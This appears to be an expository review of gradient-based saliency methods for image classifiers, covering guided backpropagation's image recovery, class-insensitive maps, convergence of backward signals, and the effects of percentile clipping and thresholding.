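DeconvNet's maps of the random network were noise, yet its maps of trained networks often show clear objects. Max-pooling explains the difference. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, had already pointed out that DeconvNet takes almost all its information about the specific image from the pooling layers. Nie and colleagues show that this is enough to recover a picture because the largest value in a pooling block usually comes from a filter that fired, so sending the signal back to that position has much the same effect as the forward check at a ReLU.

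The positions that max-pooling selects only partly match the positions where the filter fired. If no filter response in a block is positive, the ReLU sets them all to zero, but the pooling layer still selects one and DeconvNet sends a signal there. If the responses are 2, 5, −1 and 3, the signal goes only to the 5, although the filter also fired at two other positions. Nie and colleagues suggest that these mismatches cause the texture-like artefacts in DeconvNet maps. When they added max-pooling to their random network, the DeconvNet map became recognisable, but the plain gradient still looked like noise.

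Guided backpropagation depends less on pooling. When Mahendran and Vedaldi discarded the recorded pooling positions and sent every signal to the centre of its block, the guided image of the trilobite stayed clear. They ranked the backward ReLU as the main cause of sharpness, followed by the forward check and then the pooling positions.

Nie and colleagues extend the theory to deep random networks by arguing that the signals arriving at the lowest ReLUs still behave like independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero. If so, these signals can take the place of the upper weights in the small network, and the same calculation applies. This step is an approximation that assumes very wide layers, in which a single weight has no effect on whether a unit fires.

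That assumption seems incomplete, because the averaging argument should also apply in the second layer. The units that fire there have weights that align slightly with the first layer's output. This slight alignment adds up over many units, so the returning signals should partly resemble that output. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* does include a cumulative effect, in which the map aligns better with the input as more layers remove negative signals. One of its theorems is also an idealisation, because it requires weight vectors of equal length at right angles to one another. If the effect is real, it makes image recovery easier in deep networks.

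The experiments support the broad prediction. In a VGG-16 with random weights, both guided backpropagation and DeconvNet reproduced the cat in fine detail, while the plain gradient was noise. The maps for ResNet-50, a deeper network, were similar but had additional grid-like textures. Nie and colleagues suspected that the textures came from its skip connections, which carry signals past some layers, but left this for later work.

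### From random to trained weights

Training changes the map because the filters no longer point equally in all directions. Nie and colleagues sketch a case where all the filters lie within a narrow cone, so some patches activate no filter. They call the region where these patches lie the "dead zone", and anything in it disappears from the map.

Suppose a layer has only two filters, (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2). The patch (−2, 1) gives responses of −1.8 and −2.2, which are both negative, so it contributes nothing. The patch (2, 1) activates both filters, but their average is (1, 0), which points in a different direction from the patch. Trained filters can therefore remove some patches and distort others. Nie and colleagues call this partial image recovery.

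To explain why the class still makes little difference, they write the map for a class in VGG-16 as a weighted sum of maps for the units in the first fully connected layer. The backward ReLU ensures that none of the weights is negative, so if every unit's map shows roughly the same filtered image, the sum shows it too, and the choice of class affects only the overall strength.

Nie and colleagues do not prove this for trained networks. The sum is only approximate, because negative signals from one unit can cancel positive signals from another before they reach the next ReLU. The claim that all units have similar maps depends on treating their weights as random Gaussian numbers. To support this, they plotted histograms of the weights of two randomly chosen units. A histogram shows how often each value occurs but not where, so sorting a unit's weights by size would remove any randomness in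 their arrangement without changing the histogram.

Arora, Liang and Ma (2015) gave some earlier support for this kind of approximation in *Why are deep nets reversible*. They proposed that trained fully connected layers share many overall properties with random matrices, and tested the idea on networks such as AlexNet, but stressed that this does not mean the weights are uncorrelated. The theorem about random networks therefore makes partial recovery in trained networks plausible, but the case for it depends on experiments.

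In *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) measured how much information about the input trained layers preserve. For each layer of nine image classifiers, they tried to reconstruct the patches that entered the layer from the values that came out. Among layers with filters larger than 1 × 1, they could recover close to 100% of the variation in the first layer. In seven of the networks, including VGG-16, this share fell to between 10% and 40% in the last such layer.

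Some trained layers preserved more of the input than random layers of the same shape, and others preserved less. But random filters tended to preserve less when Spiridonov and colleagues adjusted them to fire as often as the trained ones. This fits the idea that patches disappear when too few filters respond to them. The evidence is only indirect for guided backpropagation, because they fitted a separate decoder to each layer and used the strength of every response, whereas the guided rule uses only whether each ReLU was active.

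### Testing recovery in VGG-16

If a guided map is mostly a filtered copy of the input image, it should barely change when the class changes. Nie and colleagues tested this on 10,000 ImageNet test images. For each image, they made maps for two randomly chosen logits and calculated the Euclidean distance between the maps. The average distance was much larger for the plain gradient than for guided backpropagation or DeconvNet, both in a trained VGG-16 and in a VGG-16 with random weights.

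The small distances for guided backpropagation are strong evidence that the choice of class hardly affects its maps. The large distances for the plain gradient are harder to interpret, because the classes mean nothing in a random network. A large distance there shows only that the map depends on the weights of the chosen logit, not that it highlights the pixels relevant to each class.

Nie and colleagues also tested an adversarial image, which they made by shifting each pixel value in a photograph of a panda slightly in a direction that increased the network's error. The picture still looked like a panda to a person, but VGG-16 classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The plain gradient changed substantially, while the guided and DeconvNet maps stayed almost the same, as copies of the nearly unchanged photograph would.

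The panda test illustrates image recovery well but is weaker evidence that the plain gradient explains the class. Smilkov and colleagues had found that plain gradients fluctuate sharply under imperceptible noise even when the classification stays the same. The test had no control image with an equally small random change that left the class unchanged, so it cannot separate the effect of the new class from this general instability.

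The last set of experiments mixed trained and random weights to find out which layers remove parts of the photograph. Nie and colleagues loaded the trained weights of VGG-16 up to a chosen layer and left all later layers random. The more trained convolutional layers they included, the more of the background the guided map lost. Once the trained weights reached the first layer of the fifth convolutional block, adding those of the remaining layers, including all the fully connected ones, made almost no difference. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) studied how backward signals converge in related methods and considered their results consistent with this theory.

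They then did the reverse, keeping all the trained weights except those of one layer. The effect depended on which layer they randomised:

| Layer with random weights | Guided map |
|---|---|
| First layer of the first block | Blurry |
| First layer of the third block | Clean, with much of the background |
| First layer of the fifth block | Clean, without the background |

The early convolutional layers therefore considerably affect the map. Nie and colleagues go too far when they describe guided backpropagation as in principle unrelated to the network's decisions, because the filters that remove the background also supply the information that later layers use to classify the image. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* views the missing background more favourably and uses it to locate the layers where the network loses information about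 the input.

The parts of the image that survive are also more useful than a random selection of patches. Mahendran and Vedaldi used saliency maps to separate objects from their backgrounds in 4,276 ImageNet photographs, passing each map to GrabCut, a program that divides an image into foreground and background. They scored the results by intersection over union, the area shared by the predicted and true object regions divided by the total area they cover. With VGG-16, the guided rule and the plain gradient both scored 56.3%, compared with 48.2% for DeconvNet and 46.3% for a blob that was the same for every photograph. More than half of the object categories were not among the classes the network had learned, so the maps could pick out foreground objects even when the network had no logit for them.

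## Why maps for different classes look alike

Guided maps for two different classes in the same photograph are often hard to tell apart. Mahendran and Vedaldi noticed this in 2016, before Nie and colleagues' class-swap test, and traced it to the information that the backward pass takes from the forward pass. The starting signal identifies the neuron to explain, but the rest of the information comes from the record of which ReLUs were active and which positions held the maximum in the max-pooling layers. This record is the same for every class.

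"Salient Deconvolutional Networks" tested whether the maps depend more on the starting signal or on the record AlexNet keeps from its forward pass. The experiment kept the record for one photograph fixed and started the signal from the most active neuron, then from another neuron chosen at random, and then from a random positive mixture of all the neurons in the layer. Judged by eye, the maps barely changed, especially when the signal started deep in the network. This was true of DeconvNet, the plain gradient and DeSaliNet, the paper's close equivalent of guided backpropagation.

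When the signal started at a class neuron, DeconvNet's maps were nearly uniform across the image. The other two methods picked out the same foreground object whichever class neuron was chosen. Mahendran and Vedaldi concluded that such maps provide little information about individual neurons, particularly deep ones.

### Measuring class sensitivity

*There and Back Again* (Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues, 2020) compared two maps for each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one for the class to which VGG-16 gave the highest probability and one for the class to which it gave the lowest. For guided backpropagation, the rank correlation between the two maps was close to 1 at every layer tested.

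Khakzar, Baselizadeh and Navab (2020) repeated this comparison on PASCAL VOC 2007 in *Rethinking Positive Aggregation and Propagation of Gradients in Gradient-based Saliency Methods*, using the rank correlation between descriptions of the edges in each map. They also used the pointing game, which counts how often the brightest pixel in a map lies on the object being explained. For photographs with several kinds of object, they first made a separate map for each class. In a restricted version, they made only the map for the network's top class and scored it against all the objects. A method that ignores the class should score about the same in both versions.

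To find the cause, they compared guided backpropagation, RectGrad and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which all favour positive signals, with versions that do not. For guided backpropagation, that version is the plain gradient. RectGrad blocks a signal unless its product with the unit's activation exceeds a threshold, and the modified version also lets large negative products through.

| Method | Correlation between classes | Pointing game (%) | Restricted version (%) |
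|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 0.99 | 48.7 | 47.5 |
| Plain gradient | 0.44 | 52.7 | 45.1 |
| RectGrad | 0.99 | 51.2 | 50.0 |
| RectGrad, modified | 0.72 | 59.5 | 53.8 |
| LRP, positive contributions only | 0.99 | 50.6 | 50.0 |
| LRP, both signs | 0.59 | 51.1 | 44.2 |

The correlation fell in all three pairs once negative signals could pass. This drop is good evidence that blocking those signals causes much of the similarity, but weaker evidence that the plain gradient explains the class well. Khakzar and colleagues found that plain gradient maps also looked much the same for different classes in many photographs, as Mahendran and Vedaldi had seen earlier.

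A method can also produce dissimilar maps for different classes without explaining anything, since fresh random noise for each class would give a correlation close to zero. Li, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods*, therefore treat low correlation as necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation.

Distances between maps have a different weakness, because maps that are entirely zero can inflate them. *Mutual Information Preserving Back-propagation* (2021) used VGG-19 to compare maps for two fixed classes across 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Like Nie and colleagues, it found small distances for guided backpropagation and DeconvNet. Deep Taylor Decomposition, a method closely related to LRP, had a larger distance than either, but only because one of its two maps was sometimes entirely zero. Otherwise, its two maps were almost identical.

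### How repeated multiplication removes the class

Sixt and colleagues proposed a mechanism that could make maps for different classes look alike even if the maps don't resemble the photograph. In many backward rules, each layer multiplies the signal by a matrix. If these matrices have no negative entries, different starting signals tend to converge towards the same direction.

The matrix

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

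shows this on a small scale. Suppose that one class starts with the signal (1, 0) and another with (0, 1), and that every layer multiplies the signal by $A$. Cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

| Steps | First class | Second class | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
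| 1 | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | 0.8 |
| 2 | (5, 4) | (4, 5) | 0.976 |
| 3 | (14, 13) | (13, 14) | 0.997 |

Both starting signals contain the same amount of (1, 1), which $A$ triples at each step. They differ only in their amount of (1, −1), which $A$ leaves unchanged. After three steps, the difference between the signals is still (1, −1), but the part they share is 27 times as large.

Sixt and colleagues proved a general version for an endless product of non-negative matrices. The matrices must settle towards a limit, and this limit must not have a column of zeros or two columns at right angles to each other. The product then approaches a matrix of rank one, which can be written as $C = c\gamma^T$ for two fixed vectors $c$ and $\gamma$. For any starting signal $v$,

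$$Cv = (\gamma^T v)\,c$$

so the signal can change the length of the result, and possibly its sign, but the direction is always that of $c$. The proof follows the columns of the product. Each new column is a positive mixture of the previous ones, so it lies inside the cone they span, and this cone narrows until only one direction remains.

Real networks have a limited number of layers, so the speed of convergence matters. Sixt and colleagues simulated it with random non-negative matrices based on the layer sizes of VGG-16, and the columns became identical up to rounding error after seven multiplications. They simplified the filters to 1 × 1, but in a real convolutional layer each filter covers a small area, so signals in distant parts of the image take longer to mix.

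The theorem applies to LRP when it uses only positive contributions, and to Deep Taylor Decomposition and Excitation Backpropagation, which use the same rule. This rule divides each unit's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their positive contributions, so the matrices have no negative entries.

### From non-negative weights to guided backpropagation

Guided backpropagation removes negative signals but keeps negative weights, so its matrices have entries of both signs. The backward ReLU also means the whole pass is not a single matrix product. The theorem therefore does not cover guided backpropagation. Sixt and colleagues say the method fails in a different way and refer to Nie and colleagues for the theory.

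Removing negative signals can still make different signals converge. Consider the matrix

$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

On its own, $B$ rotates and stretches every vector by the same amount, so (1, 0) and (0, 1) stay at right angles forever. With the guided rule, and assuming that every forward gate is open, any negative number becomes zero after each multiplication:

| Steps | First class | Second class | Cosine similarity |
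|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | (0, 2) | 0.447 |
| 2 | (3, 4) | (0, 4) | 0.8 |
| 3 | (2, 11) | (0, 8) | 0.984 |
| 4 | (0, 24) | (0, 16) | 1 |

After four steps, the two signals differ only in strength. This does not happen with all weights. If the matrix has 2 on the diagonal and −1 elsewhere, the guided rule turns (1, 0) into (2, 0), then (4, 0) and so on, while (0, 1) becomes (0, 2), then (0, 4), so the two signals never get closer in direction. Whether guided backpropagation converges therefore depends on the network's weights and has to be measured.

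### Which methods converged

Sixt and colleagues introduced cosine similarity convergence to measure this. They replaced the backward signal at a chosen layer with a random Gaussian vector and propagated it back toward the input, then repeated this with a second random vector. At each layer, they calculated the cosine similarity between the two results. Values near 1 mean that the layers passed so far have erased most of the difference in direction.

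The experiments used VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small CIFAR-10 classifier with four convolutional and two fully connected layers. Each experiment covered 200 validation images, with five random vectors per image. The tested methods included guided backpropagation, DeconvNet, RectGrad, several versions of LRP, Deep Taylor Decomposition, PatternAttribution and DeepLIFT.

All the methods except DeepLIFT and LRP-z reached a median similarity of at least 0.99. LRP-z is the basic version of LRP and keeps positive and negative contributions together. In networks built from linear layers, ReLUs and max-pooling, it equals the plain gradient multiplied by the input, and the plain gradient does not converge either. A version of LRP that gives negative contributions a large weight converged less strongly on VGG-16, but its maps were noisier. LRP with only positive contributions reached a similarity within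 a millionth of 1, even on the small network.

DeepLIFT tracks positive and negative relevance separately but lets each influence the other at every linear layer. When Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction, DeepLIFT converged too. This result and the paired comparisons by Khakzar and colleagues are strong evidence that negative signals help keep the maps for different classes distinct.

In a second test, which used real classes, Sixt and colleagues made two maps for each image, one for the correct logit and one for a random logit. The structural similarity between the two maps was very close to 1 for the methods that converged, and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the rest. They suggest that few people had noticed the problem because images in the standard datasets usually contain objects of only one class, so a map that always highlights the main object looks right.

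A high convergence score still allows some differences. In convolutional layers, the measure computes the cosine similarity of the two signals separately at each position, which ignores their lengths. Suppose one signal is (1, 2) at the left of the image and (3, 6) at the right, and the other is (3, 6) at the left and (1, 2) at the right. The cosine similarity is 1 at both positions but 0.6 for the whole image, because the signals are strong on opposite sides. Sixt and colleagues saw a similar effect when they combined two versions of LRP in VGG-16. The fully connected layers could make regions of the map brighter or darker but could not change the details inside them.

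### Class information in guided maps

Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Saliency Methods for Explaining Adversarial Attacks*, disputed the conclusion that guided maps contain no class information. They adapted a trained VGG-16 to PASCAL VOC 2012, chose validation photographs with several labelled classes and made a guided map for each class. They then compared the maps in pairs.

They first reduced each map to two values, depending on whether the guided rule had let any signal through to a pixel. The share of pixels on which two maps agreed was close to 1 for all pairs. Next they went back to the original values and compared the averages $m_1$ and $m_2$ of the two maps:

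$$\text{difference} = \frac{|m_1 - m_2|}{\max(m_1, m_2)}$$

The maps in some pairs were equally strong on average, but in others one map was up to five times as strong as the other. Gu and Tresp point out that this difference isn't visible in published maps, because software usually rescales each map to the same brightness range before displaying it.

The averages show that the maps depend on the class, but not that they highlight different parts of the image. For example, if one map is exactly five times the other, the difference is 0.8, but they look the same after rescaling. This is consistent with Nie and colleagues' theory, which predicts that the class mainly affects a map's overall strength.

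The proposed enhancement looks for differences in position as well. For each colour channel, Gu and Tresp divide the map by the sum of its values, subtract the map for another class and keep what is positive. With $s^k$ and $s^m$ as the maps for classes $k$ and $m$ in one channel, and bars for the sums, the result for class $k$ is

$$D^k = \max\left(0,\; \frac{s^k}{|s^k|} - \frac{s^m}{|s^m|}\right)$$

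The three colour channels are treated separately because the network's sensitivity to a colour can vary with the class. If all three shared one sum, a channel that is much weaker for class $k$ could disappear entirely from the enhanced map for that class.

The formula turns the earlier signals (14, 13) and (13, 14) into (1/27, 0) for the first class and (0, 1/27) for the second. Each enhanced map now highlights a different pixel, the one where its class's signal started, even though the signals had a cosine similarity of 0.997 before enhancement.

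Gu and Tresp tested the method on adversarial images for VGG-16. Ordinary guided maps looked the same before and after the attack, as in Nie and colleagues' panda test, but the enhanced maps changed. In one example, the enhanced map highlighted a vulture's head when the attack failed and its wings when the network mistook the bird for a kite.

Examples like this are weak evidence, because subtracting two slightly different maps always leaves something visible. A stronger test ranked the pixels of adversarial images by each method's scores and altered the highest-ranked ones. The classifier recovered more of its accuracy when the pixels were chosen using the enhanced maps than when they were chosen using the other methods, which suggests that the remaining differences are related to the classification.

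A more direct test would check whether the enhanced map for "dog" highlights the dog and the map for "cat" highlights the cat. Gu and Tresp had suitable photographs but did not report such a test.

Both findings can therefore be true. If two maps have the same standard deviation and a Pearson correlation of 0.99, the standard deviation of their difference is $\sqrt{2(1 - 0.99)}$, or about 14%, of that of either map. A computer can easily measure this difference, but a viewer comparing two detailed pictures would probably miss it. The difference also has little effect on the most prominent part of a guided map, since the pointing game score fell by only 1.2 points when the map for the top class replaced the maps for the other classes.

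Subtracting the maps makes their differences visible but does not make the backward pass more sensitive to the class. Sixt and colleagues raise this objection to a related method that subtracts two LRP maps. Such a method depends on the small difference left after subtraction, which could shrink further in a network with more layers.

### Alignment with the input

The convergence argument explains why signals for different classes converge on the same direction, but not why that direction should look like the input image. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* proposes an explanation for guided backpropagation, RectGrad, LRP and Deep Taylor Decomposition. It argues that their maps represent the information the network used from the input, and that reading them as pixel importance scores is a mistake.

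The argument groups these methods under what it calls the negative filtering rule. A backward rule belongs to this group if it removes some terms from the ordinary gradient calculation and thereby increases the dot product between the signal and the layer's activations. For guided backpropagation, this is easy to check. Let $a_i$ be the activations of the units in one layer and $r_i$ the signals that reach them from above. If the layer has no constant terms, the dot product between the plain gradient signal one layer further down and the activations there is

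$$\sum_i a_i r_i$$

Activations after a ReLU are never negative, so only a negative signal can lower the sum of the activations multiplied by their signals. With activations of 3 and 1 and signals of 2 and −4, the sum is 6 − 4 = 2. Guided backpropagation sets the negative signal to zero, which raises the sum to 6.

The activations are the same whichever class the user selects. If every layer makes the signal more similar to them, signals for different classes should grow to resemble the same activations and finally the same image. This fits the convergence that Sixt and colleagues measured and Mahendran and Vedaldi's experiment with different starting neurons. But this argument is not a proof, because removing signals also changes the length of the resulting vector, so a larger dot product does not always mean a larger cosine similarity.

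The main experiment measured the cosine similarity between the saliency map and the photograph. It applied the guided rule in the top layers of VGG-16 and the plain gradient rule in the rest, then extended the guided rule downwards layer by layer. The similarity rose as more layers used the guided rule, whether the weights were random or trained, but it was lower with trained weights. Replacing the signal at a layer with that layer's own activations raised the similarity further.

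*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* also tested whether the choice of starting neurons matters. It started the backward pass from either the strongest 10% of a layer's activations or the weakest 10% of its nonzero activations. In low layers, the two maps differed in how well they matched the photograph, but this difference disappeared in high layers. A map that starts near the output is therefore almost the same whichever group it is supposed to explain.

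Another experiment tried to distinguish the alignment account from the convergence theory. Under the alignment account, random weights should leave the maps largely intact, but removing most of the weights should damage them, because too few are left to average out to the image. The experiment kept only 0.25% of the input neurons in fully connected layers, and only the first row and column of each convolutional filter. The maps lost much more of their content than with random weights.

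The paper takes this as evidence against Sixt and colleagues' theory, which it interprets as predicting that no change to the top layers will affect the maps. That interpretation is too broad, because their theorem excludes sequences of matrices whose limit has a column of zeros, which removing weights can easily produce. They also never applied the theorem to guided backpropagation. The result supports the alignment account but does not refute the theorem.

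*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* tested the claim that guided maps show the information used in a decision. It rescaled the maps to the range of ordinary images, fed them back into a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, and compared the contributions to the chosen logit with those for the original image. The images fell into two groups, one where the map produced much the same contributions as the original and one where it did not. The network had classified the original images correctly more often in the first group.

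This shows that guided maps keep details the network can use, and that how much they keep is related to the network's accuracy. But a filtered copy of the photograph could do the same, since the outline of a horse may be enough for a network to recognise a horse. The experiment did not test whether the result depends on which class the map was made for, so it does not show that the map explains the choice of "horse" over "dog".

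## What percentile clipping and thresholding do to the map

Guided backpropagation is reputed to produce maps that percentile operations leave unchanged. No published experiment appears to test this directly with a stated operation, network and set of images. The closest evidence comes from the arithmetic of percentiles and from experiments run for other purposes.

The claim is also vague, because "percentile operation" can mean at least three things:

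- Clipping caps the scores above a chosen percentile of the finished map, so that a few extreme pixels do not darken the rest of the picture.
- Masking keeps the pixels whose scores exceed a chosen percentile of the finished map and sets the others to zero.
- Layer-wise thresholding acts during the backward pass. At each ReLU layer, it blocks the signals of units whose scores do not exceed a percentile of that layer's scores.

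If $s_i$ is the score of pixel $i$ and $t$ is the chosen percentile of the map, the two operations on the finished map are

$$\text{Clipping:}\;\; \min(s_i, t) \qquad\qquad \text{Masking:}\;\; s_i \cdot \mathbf{1}[s_i > t]$$

### Clipping for display

Smilkov and colleagues recommended capping scores at the 99th percentile, which lowers only the highest scores. The other pixels become brighter when the software then divides the map by its new maximum. *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* describes a recipe that ends with the cap followed by this scaling to the range from 0 to 1.

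Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Principled Visualizations for Deep Network Attributions*, measured how much capping the scores can change the displayed map. Their main example was a photograph of a fireboat, explained with integrated gradients. This method averages the gradients along a path from a reference image, here a black one, to the photograph, and multiplies the average by the difference between the two images. Without a cap, the displayed map looked much like one showing only the 500 highest-scoring pixels, which held 7.7% of the map's total magnitude.

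They then asked how bright the last pixel needed to cover 75% of the positive scores would be. The highest score was about 25 times this pixel's score, so on a display scale from 0 to 255 the pixel had a brightness of about 10, which looks black. Capping scores at the 99th percentile reduced the ratio to 5 and raised the pixel's brightness to about 50, which is visible, but it also made the top 1% of pixels equally bright.

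In a sample of 63 images, guided maps had the same long tail of small scores. Only the top 500 or so pixels were visible in an uncapped guided map of about a million pixels. Capping at the 99th percentile gives about 10,000 pixels full brightness, so it must change the picture considerably. The invariance claim is therefore probably false if it refers to clipping for display.

Clipping also affects how people judge a map. Sundararajan and colleagues showed ophthalmologists two versions of the same integrated gradients map for each of 87 retinal photographs, one unclipped and one with values capped at the 95th percentile and set to zero below the 30th. The ophthalmologists preferred the unclipped version about twice as often. It missed important features more often but highlighted irrelevant ones less often. The researchers concluded that their cutoffs had probably been too aggressive.

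### Masking and the order of the scores

Masking does have an invariance, but it belongs to every saliency method. Suppose a function $g$ is strictly increasing, meaning that a higher score always stays higher after rescaling. The percentile of the rescaled map is then $g(t)$, and

$$g(s_i) > g(t) \quad \text{exactly when} \quad s_i > t$$

The mask therefore selects the same pixels before and after rescaling, such as doubling all the scores or taking the square root of non-negative scores.

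If no two pixels have the same score, the choice of percentile changes the mask substantially for any network and saliency method. A mask at the 10th percentile keeps 90% of the pixels, and a mask at the 50th keeps half, all of which are also in the first mask. The two masks therefore share five ninths of the pixels that either one selects. The overlap can only be larger if many scores are tied.

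Zeros are the obvious source of ties. Compare a sparse map with the ten scores 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 4 and 9 with one that has the scores 1 to 10:

| Mask above the | Sparse map: threshold | Sparse map: pixels kept | Scores 1 to 10: pixels kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 0 | 4 | 9 |
| 30th percentile | 0 | 4 | 7 |
| 50th percentile | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| 70th percentile | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Masking the sparse map at any threshold up to the 60th percentile removes only zeros, so it leaves the map unchanged. In general, if a share $z$ of the scores are zero and the rest are positive, every percentile threshold up to $z$ leaves the map unchanged. Above $z$, each increase in the threshold removes as many additional pixels from the sparse map as from any other map.

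Because of the same zeros, a low cap erases the sparse map. Its 50th percentile is 0, so clipping there sets every positive score to 0. A map can therefore be completely stable under masking but very unstable under clipping at the same percentile.

The result also depends on whether the rule keeps scores equal to the threshold. The masks above keep only scores strictly greater than it. A rule that also keeps scores equal to it would select all ten pixels of the sparse map at the 50th percentile. *Guided AbsoluteGrad* (Huang and Liu, 2024) scores saliency maps with this second kind of rule, restoring the pixels at or above successive percentiles down to the 50th. For a map without negative scores in which more than half the pixels are zero, the last step would restore the whole photograph.

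### How sparse real guided maps are

The example would explain guided backpropagation's reputation if its maps were mostly zeros. Joshi and Guerzhoy (2023) come closest to saying that they are, in *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks*. They retrained VGG-16 to detect which way up a photograph is, and explained its answers with a variant of guided backpropagation. Most pixels in their maps were black, and they state that the maps contain many more zeros than the plain gradient, but they give no counts.

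Their explanation is that a pixel appears only if a chain of active ReLUs and positive derivatives connects it to the output, including the step from the first layer to the pixel. The standard rule keeps negative values at the pixels, so their variant probably creates zeros that an ordinary guided map lacks. Software that sets negative scores to zero for display would have the same effect.

Exact zeros are harder to get under the standard rule. The first layer of VGG-16 has 64 filters of 3 × 3 pixels, so each pixel away from the border receives signals from 9 × 64 = 576 ReLUs. Unless the signals cancel exactly, the pixel's score is zero only if none of the 576 passes anything on. If each ReLU blocked its signal 99% of the time, independently of the others, this would happen at about 0.3% of pixels ($0.99^{576} \approx 0.003$). Blocked signals surely cluster in real photographs, so the true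 share could be much higher. Even so, a pixel that looks black may still have a nonzero score.

Plain backgrounds are not reliably black in guided backpropagation maps. Smilkov and colleagues inspected 200 images and found that the method gave the sharpest maps but was prone to failure, especially on images with a uniform background.

Scores close to zero can make a map look the same after thresholding, even without ties. Suppose the six zeros in the sparse map become 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05 and 0.06. Masks at the 10th, 30th and 50th percentiles now keep nine, seven and five pixels, just as they do for the scores 1 to 10. But the mask at the 50th percentile removes less than 1% of the map's total, and the pixels it removes had a brightness below 2 on the scale from 0 to 255, so nobody would see the difference.

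Real guided maps at least roughly resemble this second example. Sundararajan and colleagues found that about 150,000 of a million pixels held 80% of the total magnitude. The other 85% or so of pixels held the remaining 20%, so the dimmest half of the map holds at most its proportional share of that, about 12% of the total. Removing that half would probably change the picture very little. The pixel count was about the same for integrated gradients and for the plain gradient multiplied by the image, so this stability isn't special to guided backpropagation.

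The choice of threshold matters at high percentiles. *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (2025) took the absolute values of the maps, blurred them slightly, and then masked them. It used the 99th percentile for brain scans and the 95th for natural images because these gave the best scores in nearly all cases. Thresholds above the 99th percentile left too few pixels to interpret.

Blurring the map before thresholding also breaks ties. If each pixel in the row (0, 0, 9, 0, 0) becomes a weighted average, with half the weight on itself and a quarter on each neighbour, the result is (0, 2.25, 4.5, 2.25, 0). Two of the four zeros are now positive, so a smaller range of percentiles produces identical masks. Two groups could therefore reach different conclusions about stability from the same guided map because only one of them smoothed it.

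### Signs and tied ranks

Taking absolute values can change which pixels a mask selects, because it does not always preserve the order of the scores. Suppose a sparse map has ten pixels with scores of −4, −1, 0 (six times), 2 and 9. The masks from the 30th to the 80th percentile are identical and keep only the pixels with scores of 2 and 9. With absolute values, the masks are identical from the lowest percentiles to the 60th and keep four pixels, including the two whose scores were negative.

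*A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) trained networks to respond to a planted pattern, so the region a good map should highlight was known in advance. Signed and absolute versions of the same scores highlighted notably different regions, and all three gradient-based methods in the benchmark did better with absolute values on every dataset. The invariance claim is therefore incomplete unless it specifies how the map treats signs.

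Zeros can also make two unrelated maps appear similar. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note About*, took pairs of random vectors with 784 positive entries, the number of pixels in an MNIST digit, and set the same entries to zero in both. With half the entries at zero, the Spearman rank correlation was already above 0.8, although the other entries were unrelated.

A short calculation gives the size of the effect. Let $z$ be the share of pixels that are zero in both maps, and write the ranks as fractions of the number of pixels. The zeros share an average rank of $z/2$, while the positive scores have an average rank of $(1+z)/2$. This gap is common to both maps and adds $z(1-z)/4$ to their covariance. The order among the positive scores adds $(1-z)^3/12$ to the variance of each map but nothing to the covariance, because the two orders are unrelated. For large maps the correlation is therefore

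$$\rho = \frac{z(1-z)/4}{z(1-z)/4 + (1-z)^3/12} = \frac{3z}{3z + (1-z)^2}$$

| Share of shared zeros | Rank correlation of otherwise unrelated maps |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.48 |
| 50% | 0.86 |
| 80% | 0.98 |

Gu and Tresp found that guided backpropagation maps for different classes have their zeros in nearly the same places, so a high rank correlation between two such maps may partly reflect the shared zeros. To produce a correlation of 0.99 on their own, though, the shared zeros would have to make up about 84% of the map.

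Zeros shared by two maps add to their rank correlation only when the maps have no negative scores. If positive and negative scores are equally common and the signs in one map are unrelated to those in the other, the zeros sit in the middle of both rankings and add no correlation. Taking absolute values moves them to the bottom, which is one reason the treatment of signs became important in the dispute about networks with random weights.

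### Thresholds inside the network

The closest published result to the invariance claim concerns Rectified Gradient, or RectGrad, which Kim and colleagues proposed as a way to remove noise during the backward pass. Its rule compares each unit's importance score, the activation $a$ multiplied by the incoming signal $R_{\text{out}}$, with a threshold $\tau$:

$$R_{\text{in}} = R_{\text{out}} \cdot \mathbf{1}[a \cdot R_{\text{out}} > \tau]$$

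RectGrad uses a separate threshold for each layer, set at the $q$-th percentile of all the scores in that layer. At the input layer, it multiplies the final signal by the input image and sets negative results to zero.

With $\tau = 0$, this is guided backpropagation multiplied by the input, again with negative results set to zero. This is because an activation after a ReLU is never negative, so the product $a \cdot R_{\text{out}}$ is positive only if both factors are positive, as the guided rule requires.

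Kim and colleagues explain their choice of score with four units whose activations are 3, 2, 1 and 0 and whose signals are 1, 10, −100 and 1,000. The scores are 3, 20, −100 and 0. A rule that looked only at activations would rank the first unit highest, and one that looked only at signals would choose the fourth, which is inactive and contributes nothing. RectGrad ranks the second unit highest. The same four units show how the percentile changes the rule:

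| Percentile | Threshold | Signals that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 25th | −100 | 1, 10 and 1,000 |
| 50th | 0 | 1 and 10, as in guided backpropagation |
| 75th | 3 | 10 |

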